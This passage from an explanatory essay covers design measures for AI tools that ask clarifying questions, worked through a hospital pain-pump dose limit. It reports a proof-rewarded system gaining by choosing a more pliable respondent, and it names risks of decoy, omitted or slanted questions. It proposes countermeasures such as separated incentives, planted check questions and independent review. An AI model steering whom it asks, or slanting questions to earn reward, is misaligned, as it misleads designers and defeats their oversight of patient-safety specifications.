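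The second way is to separate the system that asks questions from the one that gains from the result. Developers score the asking system on how well its record matches what designers intended, which they can check on projects where the intention is known. The other system builds the pump and gets credit for successful proofs. In the earlier example, a system rewarded for proofs gained 14 percentage points by asking the ward manager instead of the pharmacist. A separate asker would gain nothing from that choice, because the proof has no effect on its score.

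The separation can fail in less obvious ways. If the developers keep whichever version of the asker leads to the most proofs, they restore the link themselves. The builder might also supply the list of readings, and so control what the asker can ask about. Causal diagrams support the principle, but the experiments on steering described earlier did not test it on people. Separation also takes more work, because a team has to run, evaluate and maintain two systems.

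The third way is to list every assumption the tool made without asking. In the example with 12 ambiguities and five questions, the designer would see the other seven decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which breaking data analysis down into steps and assumptions that users could edit helped them verify and correct the results. But in the experiment on writing plans, asking people to identify an assumption did not work significantly better than a plain "Proceed" button. Designers may also approve the list without reading it, so it should start with the assumptions that could do the most harm. The list cannot include ambiguities that the tool failed to notice.

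The fourth is to have a second party, either an engineer who doesn't benefit from the outcome or a different model, draft the readings and the wording. This makes it harder for the tool to add a decoy, omit an inconvenient reading or slant a question. It is still a proposal. A second model trained on similar text may overlook the same readings as the first, and a human writer is slower and may have preferences too.

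### The pump, question by question

Suppose the hospital applies some of these measures to its limit of 10 mg in an hour. Before the session, a pharmacist from another hospital writes the options. She lists three ways to measure the hour (clock hour, rolling 60 minutes or 6-minute blocks) and three ways to treat a nurse's dose (it counts towards the limit, it doesn't count, or it counts but the pump never blocks it). Together these make nine readings of the limit.

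The hospital's safety officer ranks the ambiguities by possible harm, and the team sets a fixed selection rule. The anaesthetist and the hospital's own pharmacist separately answer every dosing question, first in their own words and then by choosing between "deliver" and "refuse", which appear in random order without a recommendation. The system that asks the questions gets no credit for successful proofs.

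| Case | Anaesthetist | Pharmacist | Readings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The patient received 10 mg at 1:59 and requests 10 mg at 2:01 | Refuse | Refuse | 6 |
| 2. The patient received 6 mg at 1:10 and a nurse orders 6 mg at 1:20 | Deliver | Refuse, later deliver | 4 |
| 3. A nurse gave 6 mg at 1:10 and the patient requests 6 mg at 1:20 | Refuse | Refuse | 2 |
| 4. The patient received 10 mg at 3:05 and requests 10 mg at 3:20 | Refuse | Refuse | 2 |

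Case 1 comes first because a mistake could double the dose. The case is concrete and easy to answer, and both respondents explain that the patient has already had an hour's worth. The tool discards the three clock-hour readings.

In case 2 the respondents disagree, so the tool discards nothing yet. They look up the hospital's policy, which is that the pump must never refuse a nurse. The pharmacist changes her answer, and the tool records both answers along with the policy. It doesn't need to mention what most other pumps do, because the hospital has already decided.

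Case 3 reverses the order of the doses. From the answer to case 2 alone, the tool could not distinguish a pump that ignores nurse doses from one that counts them but always obeys the nurse. Adding the answer to case 3 rules out the pump that ignores nurse doses.

Case 4 is a planted question, which the tool inserts at a random point in the session. All nine readings forbid the second dose, so the team knows which answer to expect. If someone had answered "deliver", either that person was not paying attention or the hospital wanted something that was not on the list, and the explanation in their own words would help show which. There are no recommendations, so there is no r to measure and the team can leave out reversed suggestions.

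The two remaining readings differ only in whether the pump uses exact 60-minute periods or 6-minute blocks. The question that would distinguish them is hard to answer, and the safety officer thinks it matters little, so the tool doesn't ask it. Instead, the tool puts "exact 60 minutes, not confirmed" at the top of its list of assumptions.

This takes eight answers and a conversation, compared with two answers for the basic loop. If each person is wrong 5% of the time, one person answering the three deciding questions makes at least one mistake in 14% of sessions. With two people whose errors are independent, both give the same wrong answer to at least one of these questions in less than 1% of sessions, and they have to confer in about 26%. If one of the five percentage points comes from a misconception they share, errors go undetected in about 3% of sessions. These figures assume that every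 conversation ends with the right answer, and nobody has tested the whole protocol.

The ward manager reviews the finished specification because she answered none of the questions. People tend to check a part less carefully after answering a question about it, as the smart-lock experiment found. She works out a few new cases by hand before seeing how the specification handles them. If it allows a patient 10 mg at 4:50 and another 10 mg at 5:10, she sends it back.
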